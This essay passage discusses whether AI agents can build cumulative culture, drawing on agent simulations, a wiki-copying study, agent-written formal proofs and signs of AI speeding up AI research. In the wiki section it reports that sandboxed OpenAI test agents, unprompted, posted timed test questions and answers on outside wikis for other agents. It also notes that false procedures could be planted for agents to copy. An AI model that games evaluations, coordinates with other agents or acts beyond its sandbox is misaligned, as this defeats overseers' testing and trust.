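Mathematicians can still build on the theorem. They have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these now hold without the assumption. Using something without understanding why it works is normal in cumulative culture, and the violin makers did it for centuries. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use on other problems, and they can't learn much from a proof nobody can read. Until somebody understands it, any new methods in those 17 million lines are likely to be more useful to other machines than to people.

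## Can AI systems accumulate culture without people?

If machines keep building on proofs and other results that people can't read, a body of knowledge could grow that people use without understanding. For this to happen, machines would need what the violin makers had: a store of knowledge that outlasts each learner, new learners who build on it, a way to pick out what works, and enough variation for some attempts to turn out better than others.

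A language model doesn't accumulate culture by itself, because its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed afterward. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to act step by step. Whatever it works out in one session is lost when the session ends, unless the agent writes it down where later agents will read it or developers use it to train the next model.

### Notes that outlive their writers

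In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin tested what happens when agents can leave notes. They put 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, with food on some squares. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps and died sooner if it ran out of energy. It could talk to its neighbours, give them energy or steal theirs, and use energy to produce offspring. It could also leave a text on a square for others to read, change, carry off or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, with each run lasting up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes.

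In the standard version, food was scarce and nobody gave the agents a task. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals to work together, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that used other agents' maps of the food.

| Version of the world | Average steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can't see any notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
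| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents told only the rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plenty of food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |

The agents who were told to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to look for food and died out.

To trace how notes built on one another, the researchers had another language model read the logs and judge which earlier notes had influenced each new one. In the standard version, the longest chain of influence averaged 175 notes. Chains stayed short when agents couldn't see notes, but the design almost guarantees this, since agents can't extend a text they can't see. In the world with plenty of food, the longest chains averaged 102 notes. The researchers took this as a sign that agents there rarely built on earlier work, but those populations also lasted only a quarter as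 long, so they had less time to do so.

The main gap in this experiment is selection. *TerraLingua* measured how unusual the notes were and how complex their language was, but not whether later notes helped agents more than earlier ones. Populations that couldn't read notes lasted longer, perhaps because their agents had less to process. Mesoudi and Thornton's definition of cumulative culture requires changes that improve performance. *TerraLingua* meets only part of that definition, because it shows that agents elaborate on what others leave behind but not that they benefit from doing so.

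### Copying without choosing

Agents have also built up a shared store of information outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed-off environments where the tests ran. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions using public statistics websites. Agents on the fourth question posted the earlier questions and their answers on the wikis so that others still on the second could prepare. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent ran for only about an hour.

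De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits that AI agents made under 1,201 usernames. They used the logs to reconstruct what each agent could have seen before it wrote. Agents chose an option about as often as it appeared in what they could have seen. A page that filled a fifth of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits got about a fifth of the choices. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too.

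The agents built their usernames from only 256 different pieces. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers who copied each piece from the last 30 names, except 7% of the time, when they invented a new one. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, and its most popular piece was about as common as the most popular one in the real data.

The simulation doesn't depend on whether one option is better than another, so although the wiki had a store, learners and a little variation, these choices show no sign of selection. They are a limited test, because it hardly matters whether an agent calls itself Scout or Helper. A better test would be whether correct answers replaced wrong ones, which De Marzo and colleagues didn't study. The store was also badly organised. 88% of the pages had no links from other pages, and the agents never made an index.

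A population that copies like this is easy to steer. De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could plant a false procedure just by writing it on a page that the next agents will read. Some people in a human group would remember the earlier procedure, but every agent on the wiki was new.

### How many learners are a million copies?

A company can run a million copies of one model at once. In Henrich's formula, larger populations improve faster, so enough copies might seem to guarantee rapid progress.

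But Henrich's formula assumes that each learner's result varies independently. Copies of one model start with the same weights and differ only through chance, their instructions, their tools and what they have read, so their results probably vary less than people's. The table uses the formula to show how much this matters, assuming that copies and people have the same learning error.

| Spread of the copies' results compared with people's | Number of people who would gain as much as a million copies |
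|---|---|
| The same | 1,000,000 |
| Half | about 750 |
| 30% | about 42 |
| 10% | about 2 |

Nobody has measured where real agents fall in this table, and their position surely depends on the task. If the copies' results spread half as widely as people's, getting them to spread 60% as widely would help as much as running 18 times as many copies.

Copies of a model may also share a blind spot. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being able to produce the idea a problem needs. A million copies of that model still have only a 30% chance of solving the problem, because either all of them can produce the idea or none can. Five models with independent blind spots would have an 83% chance. Real models would gain less, since developers train them on much of the same text.

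Giving copies different personalities may not help much. The *TerraLingua* agents had random personality traits, but their notes were just as complex on average when the researchers removed those traits. On the wiki, agents that saw only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, which De Marzo and colleagues interpret as a tendency of the model itself.

Giving copies of an AI system different experiences seems more promising. A copy that has monitored a coral reef for a year has different information from one that has read a hospital's repair records, and neither could get that information by running the same prompt again. Tools matter for the same reason. If one copy can run an experiment, the result may show that all the others are wrong.

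In Henrich's model, AI copies benefit more from low learning error (α) than from their number. An agent can reuse a working program or a checked proof exactly. If α is zero, even 100 copies with a tenth of the human spread gain about 0.5 per generation, while 1,000 people learning a craft with α = 10 lose 2.5. Being alike therefore slows the copies' progress but doesn't have to stop it, as long as they can store results exactly and tell which ones are right. AI systems don't meet that condition with ordinary prose, which loses facts and expressions of doubt as they pass it along.

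### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem twice

Computer-checked mathematics meets the condition. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical report, people set priorities and gave encouragement but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

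The first attempts failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the statements still to be proved and the smaller ones they depend on. Agents could see which statements were ready to work on, and could find and use results that others had proved. Lean rejected any proof with a gap. This let the agents build on 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than any one of them could have kept track of.

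*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run two months later, in which 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first run's. They began with 47 results proved in the first run. This looks like a ratchet, because the second group kept some of the first group's work and improved on the rest. However, the second group also used a newer model, so some of the improvement came from Anthropic's training. Anthropic also gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, which outlined the route to the proof.

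Both groups relied on a proof that people had already found. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a five-year project to formalise the theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics from the first run. He thinks the run shows how much of the existing literature machines can now check.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar example from software, in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, so the growing program had to carry results from one session to the next. Again a person chose the goal, and there was a clear test of success, whether the compiler could build the Linux operating system.

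Agents do less well without such a structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents can work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs. They struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge, which is how most human culture develops. So far, accumulation has been clearest where people set the goal and a computer could check the result. In *TerraLingua*, where the agents chose what to do, it is hard to tell whether they got better at anything.

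### Models that help build the next model

Machines could also accumulate knowledge through training, if each model helps developers make a better successor. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, provides some evidence on this. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

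This is what one would expect if AI had started to speed up AI research, but people could also have caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used much more computing power. Progress may also be less sudden than the loss figures suggest. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of what models can do show no such sudden change. To explain this gap, METR, the research organisation that published the analysis, hypothesises that models differ in how well they use additional output.

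More direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If so, each generation of AI is already helping to improve the next, though inside companies where people still decide what to build.

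In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of social change to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. This is consistent with loss falling seven times as fast as before, because loss measures improvement in AI rather than change in society. An AI might design a better heart valve in a day, but running the trials and training surgeons would still take years.

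People also need those trials to find out whether the valve works. Where selection depends on hospitals, farms or courts, machine knowledge can't grow much faster than these institutions allow. Such institutions hardly slow it down in mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues' argument therefore seems strongest for fields where results are hard to check. It would weaken if people let machines run the trials and make the decisions, which some will want to do to get the benefits sooner.

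### Whose ratchet would it be?

Wheat breeders must keep developing new varieties because rust, a fungus, evolves to attack resistant ones. Suppose AI systems take over the breeding. They choose the crosses, run the trial fields and keep their findings in files that only they can use. Yields rise by 1% a year and are about 50% higher after 40 years. By then, no person can explain why the latest variety resists rust or breed the next one.

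This is arguably still human progress, because people are better fed, and the violin makers couldn't explain their sound holes either. Under Mesoudi and Thornton's four requirements, learners don't have to be people or understand what they pass on. If homing pigeons can meet them, the wheat-breeding machines can too.

On a stricter view, knowledge belongs to a culture only if its members can carry it on. The violin makers met this standard because they could make the next violin. The BaYaka meet it as a group, since they hold their knowledge of medicinal plants between them. In the wheat example, people could pool everything they know and still not produce a new variety. If the machines stopped and rust then cut yields by 5% a year, 40 years of gains would be lost in about eight years. Harvests could then fall below their starting level, because the old breeders would have retired without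 successors.

The stricter view can go too far. People on a small island that imports all its medicines still benefit from them, even though they can't make or improve them. They do have to worry about whether the supply will continue and whether they can trust the suppliers. If machines did all the breeding, all of humanity would be in the same position, with no other people to turn to.

The harm from losing AI also depends on how far people's own work lags behind it. A country could keep a small group of breeders who produce a rust-resistant variety every few years without AI. If their best variety is ten years behind AI's best, losing AI would set the country back ten years, which would be a bad shock but one people could recover from. Keeping such a group would cost much less than requiring people to understand everything.

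People and machines could also end up with separate cultures. In *TerraLingua*, about 41% of the agents in a community read a given note written by its members, compared with 6% of agents outside it, so stores of knowledge can separate even among agents that share a model. A split between people and machines would mostly shut people out, because AI systems can read almost everything people publish, while people can't read 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic provided a written walk-through of its Fermat proof and says that formal proofs shouldn't replace explanations people can follow. Buzzard is still working on a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and doubts that Anthropic will produce one.

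Separation could have advantages, because groups that have grown apart have more to learn from each other, as in some of the models that Derex and Mesoudi describe. A machine culture that developed separately could be an unusually good source of ideas if somebody could translate them for people, as was easy to do with the strategy in Brinkmann and colleagues' game. Without translation, people get only the finished products and can't build on the ideas themselves.

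People who can't read what the machines have stored can't check it for mistakes or for anything an outsider planted there. The story of the OpenAI agents became public on September 4, more than ten weeks after they stopped editing, because four researchers and the wiki's operator recovered the logs. The agents' notes were in plain language, and a similar store in a form that only machines use would be much harder to investigate.

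Some developers want AI progress to wait until people understand AI systems better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would cross each limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring how their AI behaves. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is interested in shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

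Pachocki's proposal is about understanding AI systems, not what they discover. A similar rule for discoveries might forbid farmers from planting a new wheat variety until a breeder could explain why it resists rust. That would keep people involved in the work, but farmers could lose their harvest in a year when rust was spreading.
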